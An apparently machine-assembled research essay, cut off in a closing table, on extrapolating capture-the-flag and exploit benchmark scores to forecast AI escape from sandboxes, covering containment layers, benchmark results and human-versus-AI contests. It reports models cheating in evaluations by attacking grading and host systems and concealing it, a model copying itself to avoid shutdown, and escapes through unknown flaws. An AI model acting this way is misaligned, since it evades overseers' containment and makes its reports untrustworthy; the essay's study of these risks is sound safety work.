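# Extrapolating AI escape capability from capture-the-flag and exploit benchmarks

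## What do hacking benchmarks measure, and what would an escape forecast have to predict?

Hacking benchmarks are sets of computer-security exercises on which AI developers and government institutes test language models. The results help developers decide what safeguards a model needs before release. If scores rise at a steady rate, one might also extrapolate them to forecast when a model will be good enough at hacking to break out of the environment it works in.

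Most of the exercises take one of two forms. In a capture-the-flag (CTF) task, the model has to retrieve a secret string, the flag, from a target system. In an exploit benchmark, it has to turn flaws in real software into working exploits, or prove that it can trigger them. A flaw, or vulnerability, is a weakness that someone could use against a system. Most of the more than a dozen definitions in the glossary entry *vulnerability* from NIST, the US standards institute, are similar. An exploit is a working use of a flaw to do something the system should prevent. A known flaw is already publicly documented, whether or not the owners of a particular machine have installed the patch that repairs it. An unknown flaw, or zero-day, is one that the software's maintainers did not know of when someone found it. NIST similarly defines a zero-day attack as one that exploits a previously unknown weakness.

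Hacking benchmarks usually test an agent, which is a language model plus ordinary software that passes the model's commands to a computer and returns the results, so that the model can work through a job in many steps. The commands run in a sandbox, an isolated environment that testers build from containers or virtual machines. A container is a walled-off partition of a running computer that still relies on the kernel, the core of the host's operating system (Chandramouli, Souppaya and Scarfone, 2017, *NIST Guidance on Application Container Security*). A virtual machine is a simulated computer with a complete operating system of its own. Containment means the sandbox together with the network limits and access controls around it.

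Almost every result comes with a token budget and a success rate. The token budget is the most text, counted in word fragments called tokens, that a model may read and write in one attempt. The success rate is the share of attempts in which the model solves the task.

### What a score records

Suppose a tester builds a website for a fictional village library. Members can log in and see their own loans, but only the librarian can open the staff noticeboard, where the tester has posted a note that reads "purple-otter-41". The tester has deliberately left one flaw in the site through which an ordinary member could read the noticeboard. The model receives the site's address, a member's login and an instruction to find the note. The grading program records a 1 if the model submits "purple-otter-41" and a 0 if it doesn't.

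Real tasks are much harder than this, but their scoring is about as simple. In *Cybench* (2024), a widely used collection of CTF tasks, each task has a description, starter files and an evaluator. The agent scores 1 if it submits the right answer or if the unique string appears in the output it receives from the system.

A model that scored 1 on the library task may have found the mistake and used it. It may instead have found a copy of the note that the tester left in a public folder, or seen the solution in training because someone had posted it online. A 0 is just as uninformative, since a model that found the mistake but ran out of tokens before reaching the noticeboard gets the same score as one that never understood the site.

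In *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?*, Milner, Shao and colleagues (2026) examined step-by-step records of 1,435 attempts by six strong models at 240 tasks from four CTF benchmarks. Two judge models from different families looked for the step at which the agent attacked the target and the step at which the flag first appeared. Only 62 to 87 percent of the recovered flags came from a demonstrated exploit, depending on the benchmark, with Cybench lowest. Counting only those flags lowered every model's score by roughly a fifth (17.4 to 22.6 percent) and changed the models' ranking. The correlation between the old and new rankings was 0.60, where 1 would mean no change.

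Pure recall was rare, though. Of 127 flags that first appeared in a model's own reasoning, human reviewers attributed nine to memory and concluded that the model had properly worked out 115. The stricter count excludes those 115 too, so the discount somewhat overstates how often models got flags without solving the challenge. For a forecast, the size of the discount matters less than whether it changes over time. If a fifth of every model's score is unearned, for last year's models as well as this year's, a growth curve keeps most of its slope. Six models from about the same period can't show whether the share stays constant.

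The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that cyber evaluations can also understate the real risk when testers fail to draw out what a model can do. It cites outside groups that gave some models better supporting software and got more out of them than pre-deployment tests had shown.

### The event to forecast

Escape here means that a model gains access beyond its containment that nobody gave it. The forecast concerns one way this can happen, in which the model finds a previously unknown flaw in its own containment and uses it to get out. OpenAI (2026) reported in July that models under test had done this. People also use "escape" for at least three other things, and a benchmark score bears on each of them differently.

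Often, a model gets out through access that people left open. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes Claude models that reached the internet because a misconfiguration had left test machines connected, although the prompts said there was no connection. Anthropic contrasted this with OpenAI's case and wrote that none of its models had deliberately attempted to escape. Whether or not such an event counts as an escape, it depends little on the model's skill. Its timing depends on when people make the mistake, and a curve of model ability can't predict that. A case from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced models, is borderline. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) recounts that AISI testers deliberately gave a model internet access, and it then took unauthorised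 actions online. The access was not an escape, but the unauthorised actions might count as one.

A model may also escape through a known flaw that the operators have not yet patched. Someone else has already found and published the flaw, perhaps in text the model was trained on, and the model has to recognise that it applies and exploit it. This takes real skill, but operators can block this route by patching promptly.

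Some benchmarks use flaws that testers plant. In *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape*, Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues (2026) put a model inside a container and the flag outside it, and ran both inside a virtual machine so that a successful escape would do no harm. Each of the 18 tasks contains a documented kind of weakness for which a working exploit already exists. The team deliberately left out zero-days, calling them "an open-ended, shifting target" that would not give a controlled measurement.

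Planting flaws is a sensible choice for a benchmark, but it means that every task has a solution. Marchand and colleagues confirmed this by running a reference solution for each one. A well-maintained containment system may have a flaw that a capable searcher could find in an afternoon, one that would take a year to find, or none that anyone could find, and its operators don't know which. They can close open paths through careful configuration and fix known flaws by patching, but against an unknown flaw they can only add more layers of containment and watch for signs of trouble.

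The difficulty of escape therefore depends on what the model is escaping from. Containers are "generally considered to be a weaker form of isolation" than virtual machines, according to MITRE's *MID-015*, an entry in a public catalogue of security measures. MITRE attributes this to the operating system's kernel, which usually exposes more surface to attack than the software that runs virtual machines. Marchand and colleagues note that the largest cloud providers typically use stronger isolation, while much open-source agent software and many developers' own tools rely on standard containers. They also cite the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which recommends virtual-machine isolation as a bare minimum, with containers inside it.

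The question of when a model will be able to escape can't be answered without specifying the containment. A model that can escape an ordinary container on a developer's laptop may be far from able to escape a container inside a virtual machine on a restricted network, where it might need a separate flaw at every layer. The difficulty of escaping a given system also changes over time, because defenders keep fixing flaws in the software, increasingly using AI models to help find them.

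It matters, too, whether the forecast concerns one particular containment or the first escape from any of them. Developers run models in enormous numbers of environments, and the weakest one sets the date of the first escape. When Anthropic widened its search for incidents like its own, it scanned about 481 million transcripts. At that scale a one-in-ten-million chance per transcript would produce dozens of events. (The search found no further incidents of similar severity.)

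### From a score to a date

To get from benchmark results to a date for escape through an unknown flaw, one has to accept something like the following chain.

1. Scores measure hacking skill, and not mainly memory, luck or loose test design.
2. That skill fits on a single scale of difficulty, so that one can say how far up the scale a model reaches.
3. Progress along the scale follows a stable trend.
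4. Escape has a known place on the same scale.
5. Nothing that the tests leave out decides the outcome.

Given all five, the rest is arithmetic. Suppose the scale is the working time a human expert would need, as it is in AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. If models' reach on that scale doubles at regular intervals, then

months until escape = doubling time × log₂(difficulty of escape ÷ present reach).

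Suppose, with invented numbers, that models can complete one-hour tasks today, that the length of task they can complete doubles every six months, and that a certain escape would take an expert 32 hours. Models would then be capable of the escape after five doublings, or thirty months. Because the wait depends on the logarithm of the task's length, it would grow by only two doublings, or a year, if the escape really took 128 hours. An error of a third in the doubling time would change the whole wait by a third. The forecast also can't be relied on if the figure for the escape's difficulty is a guess. That difficulty is hard to measure when the escape depends on an undiscovered flaw, because experts can be timed only on flaws that testers already know.

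Published work does reason this way, though usually about misuse by human attackers. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) estimates how much AI assistance raises the risk of particular attacks. Its method calls for benchmarks whose tasks can be ranked by difficulty, so that the hardest task a model solves can represent its overall ability, and for a cybersecurity specialist to check the ranking. It then maps positions in the ranking to factors in a model of real-world risk, on the stated assumption that extrapolated capability gives "some indication" of how those factors rise. The paper makes the second premise explicit, along with one similar to the fourth, and relies on specialists' judgement to link benchmark tasks to real-world events.

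AISI is more cautious about its own curve. It fits an exponential to the results of the best models but says the fit is "not a future prediction, nor a fixed law". It also says its evidence does not show when AI will reach any particular capability threshold or how the measured abilities carry over to defended, real-world systems. AISI therefore offers evidence on the first three premises but does not assert the last two.

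The premises also fail in different directions. A tight token budget lowers scores, so a real escape could come sooner than the curve implies. AISI allows 2.5 million tokens per task and acknowledges that this understates what models can do. Flags captured without an exploit raise scores, and undefended targets make the tests easier than real attacks, so both suggest a later date. A forecaster who knows the premises are weak still doesn't know whether to move the predicted date earlier or later. Later sections test each premise.

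### Being able to escape and trying to

All of this concerns capability. In *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) make the usual distinction between a capability, which a model has if it would usually succeed at the task when trying, and a propensity, which is a behavioural tendency. A model can have either without the other. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) also separates competence (having an ability) from performance (showing it). A benchmark records performance, so success is decent evidence of competence, but failing is poor evidence that a model lacks it. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) states that current tests cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability.

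Hacking benchmarks mostly don't test whether a model would choose to break in, because the prompt tells it to. In the container tests, the model knows that escape is the objective. Other tests measure only what a model is inclined to do. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes 16 invented work situations in which Beam, an openly released model, has a job to do and could also weaken some control over itself, though nothing forces it to. In one, Beam learned that its operators would shut it down before it could finish, and in some runs it began copying itself elsewhere so that the copy could complete the work. Another model simulated all the tools, so the result shows what Beam would attempt, but not whether it could succeed against real controls.

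The two kinds of measurement are hard to separate in practice. Reflection AI found that several comparison models had a perfect record on the self-copying scenario because they never noticed that the shutdown would interrupt their work, so what looked like good conduct was a lack of ability. Conversely, in the container tests, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 stopped before its budget ran out in 92 percent of the attempts it failed, so its low score partly reflects a tendency to give up or decline.

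Models also don't necessarily become more inclined to attempt an escape as their skill increases. After its incidents, Anthropic simulated one of them and tested several models. Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action outside the scope of its task about 80 percent of the time, while two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, were willing about 30 percent of the time. Anthropic is cautious about how far simulation results apply to real systems, but a curve of hacking ability would not have predicted that drop. A model can also try to escape without any wish to be free. In OpenAI's July case, the models were trying to get the answers to a test.

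## How have models scored on capture-the-flag and exploit benchmarks?

Scores on hacking tests have risen steeply since 2024, and the strongest models now solve nearly every task in several older ones. The tests differ in what they give a model to start with and what they require it to do, so 20 percent on one can be harder to reach than 90 percent on another.

### Capture-the-flag tasks

*Cybench*, a benchmark from Stanford, has 40 tasks from four professional-level competitions held between 2022 and 2024. The tasks cover six areas, including cryptography, web security and forensics. Each task has a solution script, written to make sure that it can be solved.

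The first results, in August 2024, were poor. Each model had one attempt of at most 15 steps. It could generally read 6,000 tokens and write 2,000 at each step, or about 120,000 tokens in all. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 17.5 percent of the tasks, the most of the eight models, ahead of GPT-4o with 12.5 percent. No model solved a task that had taken the fastest human team more than 11 minutes, and the hardest task had taken 24 hours and 54 minutes.

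The team also broke each task into smaller questions and gave partial credit. OpenAI's o1-preview captured the flag in only 10 percent of the tasks but earned 46.8 percent of the partial credit. All-or-nothing scoring hides this kind of progress until it is nearly complete. If a task has five steps, a model that gets each one right 60 percent of the time will finish about 8 percent of such tasks, while a model that gets each one right 90 percent of the time will finish 59 percent. A fairly modest improvement in a model can therefore produce a large jump in its score.

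Cybench's later scores do look like a breakthrough. They rose from 10 percent in early 2024 to 82 percent in November 2025, according to *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* by Irregular, a company that tests models for AI developers. The first date must be when a model was released, since Cybench itself came out later. Most models stayed below 25 percent through late 2024, and the sharpest rise came in the second half of 2025.

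The 82 percent isn't strictly comparable with the early figures, because many of the scores are reported by developers and may cover only part of the benchmark. Anthropic made a more controlled comparison by giving two of its models ten attempts at each task. Claude Sonnet 3.7, released in February 2025, solved 35.9 percent, and about six months later Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 76.5 percent.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) has tracked models' hacking ability since 2023, at first by questioning them in a chat and later with its own suite of about 95 tasks. It grades the tasks by the experience a person would need. Its paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes four levels: technical non-expert, apprentice (roughly one to three years in security), practitioner (three to ten years) and expert (more than ten). Recent models get five attempts at each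 task, and the score is their average success rate.

In the spring of 2024 the best models could barely complete beginner tasks, and no model completed an expert task before April 2025. A year later, according to the AI Security Institute (AISI) report *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 73 percent of its attempts at expert tasks, with 50 million tokens for each. GLM-5.2, the strongest model that anyone could download when AISI tested it, matched the best closed models from four months earlier on a 70-task subset.

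Mythos Preview scored lower in AISI's next comparison. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports 68.6 percent for Mythos Preview, just behind OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 71.4 percent. GPT-5.4 scored 52.4 percent and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 48.6 percent. The reason for Mythos Preview's drop is unclear. A switch to a stronger version of the model is unlikely to explain it, because that should have raised the score.

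The discrepancy appears to be small, though. All four percentages are consistent with 21 expert-level tasks attempted five times each, or 105 attempts per model. If so, Mythos Preview went from 77 successes to 72, and rerunning or rescoring a single task could explain the whole difference. GPT-5.5 would lead Mythos Preview by three successful attempts, which AISI treats as within the margin of error.

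### Exploit benchmarks

CyberGym contains 1,507 flaws previously found in 188 real software projects. The model receives a description of a flaw and has to make the program crash. A crash counts only if it no longer happens on the repaired version, because otherwise the model may have hit a different flaw. Crashing a program proves that it has a flaw, but doesn't give the model control of it. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compiled about fifteen hacking benchmarks in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and considers CyberGym essentially saturated, meaning that models score so close to the maximum that the test no longer separates them. Epoch AI also found that about 5 percent of the descriptions were too vague to identify the flaw, so even a perfect model would score below 100 percent.

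CVE-Bench consists of 40 web applications with known flaws. A model scores 1 if it achieves any of eight outcomes, such as gaining access to files, and 0 otherwise. OpenAI runs 34 of the 40 and withholds the description of the flaw and the source code. It calls this the "0-day" configuration, although the flaws are already public and a model may have read about them in training.

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) gives the model a description of a flaw and an input that triggers it. The model must turn these into an exploit that runs unauthorised code, which takes much more than causing a crash. Of the 898 tasks, 520 concern ordinary application software, 185 a browser's JavaScript engine and 193 an operating system's kernel. The testers generate a fresh flag and place it where only a successful exploit can reach it. A separate AI agent then reads the record of the attempt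 and judges whether the model used the intended flaw. On 58 attempts that two human experts had also labelled, one such judge agreed with the experts on all 58 and another on 56.

Each model had one attempt of two hours per task, with the software's standard defences switched off. Mythos Preview solved 157 tasks (17.5 percent), GPT-5.5 solved 120 and GPT-5.4 solved 54. No other model solved more than 15. Some of the flaws can't be turned into a working exploit, so these scores understate how well the models did on the solvable tasks. The benchmark's creators told Epoch AI that perhaps 60 to 70 percent of the flaws can be exploited, which would put Mythos Preview at about 27 percent of the solvable tasks. With the defences switched back on, Mythos Preview succeeded again on 45 of its 157 tasks and GPT-5.5 on 21 of its 120.

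The kernel tasks come closest to escape from a container, since a container relies on its host's kernel. In these tasks the model's program runs inside a sandbox, and the flag lies beyond the sandbox's boundary. GPT-5.5 solved 22 of the 193 and Mythos Preview 12, while no other model solved more than one. Once the team restored the defences, the figures fell to eight and three. Even these successes fall short of escape through an unknown flaw, because the testers had already supplied the flaw and a way to trigger it. (SandboxEscapeBench, the container test by Marchand and colleagues, measures escape itself.)

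The scores depend heavily on what counts as success. Mythos Preview captured 226 flags and GPT-5.5 captured 210, but 69 of Mythos Preview's flags and 90 of GPT-5.5's didn't count because the model had used a flaw other than the intended one. The two models are nearly level on flags alone, but Mythos Preview leads by almost a third on the official count. Wang and colleagues had good reasons to require the intended flaw. It makes the comparison between models fairer, and a model may simply remember an easier flaw in an old version of the software. However, the flag count seems more relevant to forecasting escape, because a model trying to get out can use any flaw that works.

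Some of the low scores also reflect models giving up early or refusing tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 solved seven tasks, compared with 15 for the older Opus 4.6, and it often stopped early after deciding that a flaw was not exploitable. A trend line through those two scores would misleadingly suggest that hacking ability had fallen by half. GPT-5.4 refused 36 tasks on safety grounds.

### Cyber ranges

A cyber range is a simulated computer network in which an attack takes many linked steps. AISI's first range, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps across four subnetworks and about 20 machines. AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. The second, "Cooling Tower", is a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. Neither range has defenders. AISI gives models up to 100 million tokens per run and reports how often they complete the whole attack and how many steps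 they complete on average.

In April 2026, AISI announced that Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete "The Last Ones", in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 of the 32 steps, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. It failed to complete "Cooling Tower", but it got stuck in the office-computing part of the network, so the result is weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

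AISI then received a newer checkpoint, a version of the same model saved later in its development. It completed "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower", which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10. In the same report, AISI credited GPT-5.5 with 3 completions of "The Last Ones" in 10 attempts, up from 2 in its earlier count. AISI pointed out that ability can jump notably without a new model release. This makes a growth curve harder to draw, because versions with quite different levels of skill can share a model name. Epoch AI attributes part of the public dispute over whether Mythos Preview was better than GPT-5.5 to people comparing different checkpoints.

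By the summer, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 could nearly complete "The Last Ones", according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. The AI Security Institute (AISI) had meanwhile begun building harder ranges. The hardest so far, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted route in, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

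The Zero Energy cyber test took five months to design, build and secure, and two new OpenAI models solved it the first time they tried. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 runs that finished, at a median of 42.6 hours and $429, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the test. *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (Thesis9, 2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a set-up error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start.

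This is stronger evidence about escape than the earlier ranges provide, because AISI had not put a solution there for the models to find. It is poor evidence about the speed of progress, because one model scored zero and its successors scored 100 percent. Those scores show roughly when models passed that level of difficulty, but not how far beyond it they now are. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the range's builders had expected it to hold for a lot longer.

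### Saturation and the newer tests

Zero Energy is the latest of several tests that models have outgrown. In *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (Axios, 2026), a founder of the security company Armadin says that the company's agents had beaten every public hacking benchmark within four weeks, and that by late 2025 the company considered those benchmarks "totally saturated" and "useless". The article also cites a warning from Stanford's yearly AI Index that tests meant to last for years now saturate within months.

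Much of AISI's own suite is also saturated or close to it. Every leading model has solved all the basic tasks since at least February 2026, and GPT-5.5 reached 99 percent at practitioner level. AISI keeps its limit of 2.5 million tokens per task partly because success rates without it are too high to measure growth. Even with the limit, GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt, and each of the six is estimated to take a human expert more than eight hours. Yet it failed more than a quarter of its attempts at expert-level tasks. Its failures evidently aren't limited to the longest tasks, which makes it harder to put all hacking tasks on a single scale of difficulty.

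Once a benchmark is saturated, a model that has only just mastered it scores almost the same as a far more capable one, so the trend in scores flattens. This happened with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which had similar scores on the older benchmarks. Epoch AI could see a gap between them only after harder tests such as ExploitGym came out.

Testers have built several replacements. ExploitBench awards up to 16 points for progress towards full control over a browser's JavaScript engine. Irregular's CyScenarioBench consists of complete multi-step attacks. Claude Mythos 5 finished 36.7 percent of its runs on CyScenarioBench, Mythos Preview finished 29.2 percent, and Claude Opus 4.8 finished 16.6 percent. Google's older Gemini 3 Pro finished none.

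Other tests use current software, whose flaws aren't known in advance. GPT-5.6 Sol found several previously unknown flaws in real products while attempting Irregular's FrontierCyber tasks, and Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes three of them in general terms. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra found and exploited others that GPT-5.6 Sol had missed. In an internal OpenAI test, a model receives the current release of an open-source project and has to produce exploits with the greatest possible impact. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* reports that a version of GPT-5.6 with specialised security training did better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol.

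When a test involves finding new flaws in software, a model can't have memorised the answers, which is a great advantage. But nobody knows how many flaws the software contains, so researchers can't calculate what share a model found, which makes it hard to draw a growth curve.

The main results are below, ordered by date. Where no token limit is available, the budget column gives the number of attempts, the time limit or the cost.

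| Date | Model | Test | Result | Budget | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2024 | Best models of the time | AISI beginner tasks | Barely any completed | 2.5 million tokens | AISI |
| August 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Cybench | 17.5% | About 120,000 tokens | *Cybench* |
| February 2025 | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Cybench | 35.9% | Ten attempts per task | Anthropic |
| Autumn 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Cybench | 76.5% | Ten attempts per task | Anthropic |
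| November 2025 | Best published score | Cybench | 82% | Set by each developer | Irregular |
| April 2026 | Mythos Preview | AISI expert tasks | 73% | 50 million tokens | AISI |
| April 2026 | Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 runs | 100 million tokens | AISI |
| Spring 2026 | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 runs | 100 million tokens | AISI |
| Spring 2026 | Mythos Preview, later checkpoint | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 runs | 100 million tokens | AISI |
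| Spring 2026 | Mythos Preview, later checkpoint | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 runs | 100 million tokens | AISI |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | ExploitGym | 120 of 898 tasks | Two hours | Wang and colleagues |
| May 2026 | Mythos Preview | ExploitGym | 157 of 898 tasks | Two hours | Wang and colleagues |
| June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | CyScenarioBench | 36.7% of runs | One attempt | Epoch AI |
| December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 finished runs | Median cost $429 | Constantin |
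| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 runs | Median cost $168 | Constantin |

Token budgets grew along with the scores, and part of the apparent progress comes from the larger budgets. A run on "The Last Ones" may use about 800 times as many tokens as a 2024 attempt at Cybench.

### Contamination by published solutions

Contamination occurs when published solutions to a task end up in a model's training data. *Cybench* cites a case from the NYU CTF Dataset, which takes its tasks from a yearly university competition. Claude 3 reportedly beat the median human score on the 2022 finals but scored no points on the 2023 finals, which took place after its training data ended. The 2023 tasks may have been harder, but that alone would hardly explain such a drop.

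Contamination tends to make a growth curve too steep. In 2024, nearly all successful runs on Cybench were on tasks released after the model's training data ended. The 40 tasks haven't changed since, but each new generation of models has trained on later text, so a 2026 model could have trained on solutions to all of them. Irregular notes that the published Cybench scores include downward adjustments for contamination in some older models. Those adjustments make the rise look even steeper unless the newer scores have been corrected just as strictly.

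Memorised solutions can't explain most of the improvement. Irregular's experts design a private set of tasks to avoid overlap with public ones. On the hard tasks in that set, models scored near zero until mid-2025 and roughly 60 percent by late autumn. Both the models and the software around them changed over that period, so the jump doesn't measure the models alone. Still, its timing matches the sharp rise in Cybench scores. ExploitGym is also fairly well protected against memorisation, since many of its flaws have no complete exploit publicly available.

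### Cheating

A model can also get a flag by breaking the rules of the test. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) published *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, a study of this behaviour in its own hacking evaluations. The study defines cheating as an out-of-scope or forbidden action that reaches the goal through a shortcut the task should not permit. Common forms were searching the internet for solutions, probing the evaluation software for the answer, and attacking systems other than the target, including the one the model was running on. In the village-library example, a model that broke into the grading program to read "purple-otter-41" would be cheating, even though the task was to hack something.

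All five models in the study tried to cheat without being prompted to, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1 percent of its 475 runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6 percent, GPT-5.5 in 11.4 percent, Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1 percent and Mythos Preview in 7.8 percent. An AI monitor counted the cases and may have missed some, so AISI treats the rates as lower bounds.

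These percentages shouldn't be subtracted from the models' scores, because they include failed attempts to cheat. AISI also reviews the records by hand before it publishes a capability score, and believes that no successful cheating remains in its results. Other testers' scores may still include some. AISI mentions that cheating significantly affected an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol by METR, a research non-profit. Asking the models is not a reliable way to detect cheating, because they didn't consistently admit to it. They described it as wrong less than half the time, and their written reasoning often didn't mention it.

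Like other unearned flags, successful cheating distorts a growth curve if its share changes over time. AISI found no clear tendency for more capable models to try cheating more often. But they may well succeed more often, because many of these shortcuts are themselves hacking tasks, and AISI expects that more capable models could find methods that are harder to detect. Undetected cheating would then inflate the newest scores most and make progress look faster than it was. Giving no credit to a model caught cheating has the opposite effect, because the model might have solved the task honestly.

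The cheating is itself relevant to a forecast of escape, because a model that attacks the machine it runs on, or the systems that grade it, is doing something much closer to escape than a model that captures a flag in the intended way. In one of AISI's tests, a configuration error had made the task impossible. The model kept trying to cheat and eventually ran code on an outside internet service to try to reach AISI's evaluation systems. The attempt set off a security alert and did no damage, but AISI believes it could have succeeded against less secure infrastructure.

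## How do AI systems compare with human hackers in competitions and trials?

A benchmark score doesn't show how a model compares with people, because a score of 90 percent may be within reach of any good student or of only a handful of professionals. Competitions help because people and AI systems attempt the same new tasks under the same time limit. A few researchers have also run closer comparisons under conditions they chose.

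### Machines against machines

The earliest results come from contests without human players. In August 2016 DARPA, the US military's research agency, held the Cyber Grand Challenge. Seven automated systems spent nearly ten hours finding flaws in programs they had never seen, attacking one another and repairing their own software, without human help. They lost points if a repair broke the program. Mayhem, built by the company ForAllSecure, won $2 million, as Shapira (2026) recounts in *From mayhem to multi-agent hackers*. None of the systems used a language model, and they worked only on purpose-built programs in a simplified operating system.

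DARPA's later AI Cyber Challenge used real software. In the 2025 final, seven systems searched more than 54 million lines of open-source code in which the organisers had planted flaws. Team Atlanta, a group of university and Samsung researchers, won the $4 million first prize, according to The Record's *DARPA announces $4 million winner of AI code review competition* (2025). Together, the systems found 54 planted flaws and repaired 43. DARPA's final results give the detection rate as 86 percent, based on a total of 63 flaws, up from 37 percent in the semifinal a year earlier. Its closing slides, *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, give 77 percent, based on a total of 70.

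The systems also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted, which is closer to what escape through an unknown flaw would require.

### Human contests in 2025

In March 2025, Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, and the training company Hack The Box invited autonomous AI agents to compete against human teams. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (Petrov and Volkov, 2025) describes conditions that suited the agents. All 20 tasks involved cryptography or reverse engineering (working out what a compiled program does), and an agent could solve them without contacting another machine. Palisade had set the difficulty so that its own agent would solve about half.

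Four of the seven agents solved 19 tasks. One team had spent about 500 hours building its agent and another only 17, so a strong result didn't require much preparation. The best agent, CAI, came 20th of 403 registered teams.

CAI probably finished about as high as an agent with 19 solves could. According to Axios' *Anthropic pits Claude AI model against human hackers* (2025), 12 percent of human teams solved all 20 tasks. That is 18 or 19 of the 152 human teams that solved at least one. CAI already ranked above nearly every team it could beat on speed, and working faster would not have moved it above the teams that solved all 20.

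A week later CAI entered Cyber Apocalypse, a larger and more varied Hack The Box contest, and came 859th. *CAI* (2025) reports that it was 22nd when its developers switched it off after three hours. The other teams had several more days. Palisade's three agents solved between two and five of the 62 tasks, but about two thirds of the tasks required contact with outside machines, which Palisade hadn't designed its software to handle.

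Anthropic's *Claude is competitive with humans in (some) cyber competitions* (2025) covers seven competition entries from that year. Claude finished in the top 3 percent of PicoCTF, a contest for high-school students. It solved nothing in PlaidCTF or in the qualifier for the contest at DEF CON, a hacking conference. Both attract experts, though about 70 percent of PlaidCTF's entrants also solved nothing. In Airbnb's contest for technology companies, Claude solved 13 of 30 tasks within an hour and reached fourth place, then solved only two more in two days and fell to 39th.

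Claude also defended networks in two student competitions, in which the organisers' own hackers attack every team. It came 10th of 28 in a qualifier and 6th of 9 in the regional final. The hackers attacked Claude less aggressively in the qualifier, and in the final it didn't have to protect physical devices such as security cameras. It also failed in ways that no student would. One server showed an animated aquarium to anyone who connected, and the text that made up the fish filled Claude's working memory until it lost track of its task.

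### Human contests in 2026

By early 2026, AI was affecting who won capture-the-flag competitions. *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions* (Macaulay, Bouabid and colleagues, 2026) reports that models solved almost every binary exploitation task in the qualifier for DiceCTF, a top-level event. Models had struggled with that category longest, and one hard kernel task remained unsolved. At Insomni'hack, the winning team used AI to solve 27 of 30 tasks. The other three included a game on a physical console and a task that required deceiving the organisers in person. sylvie (2026), who helped run another contest that spring, recalls a near-consensus among friends that nobody could place well at DiceCTF without AI.

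At BSidesSF, 16 of 688 teams reached the maximum score. The winner, Veria Labs, ran several models on each task at once and used another to pass useful discoveries between them. Include Security's *CTFs in the AI Era* (2026) explains that speed decided the tie, which favours teams that can pay for more agents and faster machines. It also notes that AI still couldn't solve most tasks unaided at harder contests such as DEF CON's.

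AI working alone did less well against strong human teams. The Star's *AI and humans battle it out in a cybersecurity showdown* (2026) describes the US national student defence final in April, where up to 32 Anthropic agents came 7th of 11. In July an AI entrant came 18th in the final of Codegate, a major South Korean contest. 유's *해킹대회 첫 출전한 'AI해커' 성적표 18위···사람 넘기엔 아직* (2026) attributes victory there largely to how teams combined several AI models, so the AI entrant lost to people who were also using AI.

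The largest comparison of AI-assisted and unassisted teams is NeuroGrid, a 72-hour Hack The Box contest from November 2025. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* counts 958 active human-only teams and 120 active teams that used agents under human oversight. The assisted teams solved tasks at 3.2 times the rate of human-only teams, but the ratio fell to 1.69 among the top 5 percent, according to Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team*. The best assisted teams worked three to four times faster. Even so, a human-only team solved all 36 tasks, while the best assisted team solved 32. Teams chose which group to compete in, so some of the gap may reflect differences between the teams themselves.

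| Date | Contest | Field | What the AI could do | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | PicoCTF | 10,460 teams | Chat with a researcher at first, then its own tools | 297th, 32 of 41 tasks | Anthropic |
| March 2025 | AI vs. Humans | 403 teams | Work alone for 48 hours | Best agent 20th, 19 of 20 tasks | Petrov and Volkov |
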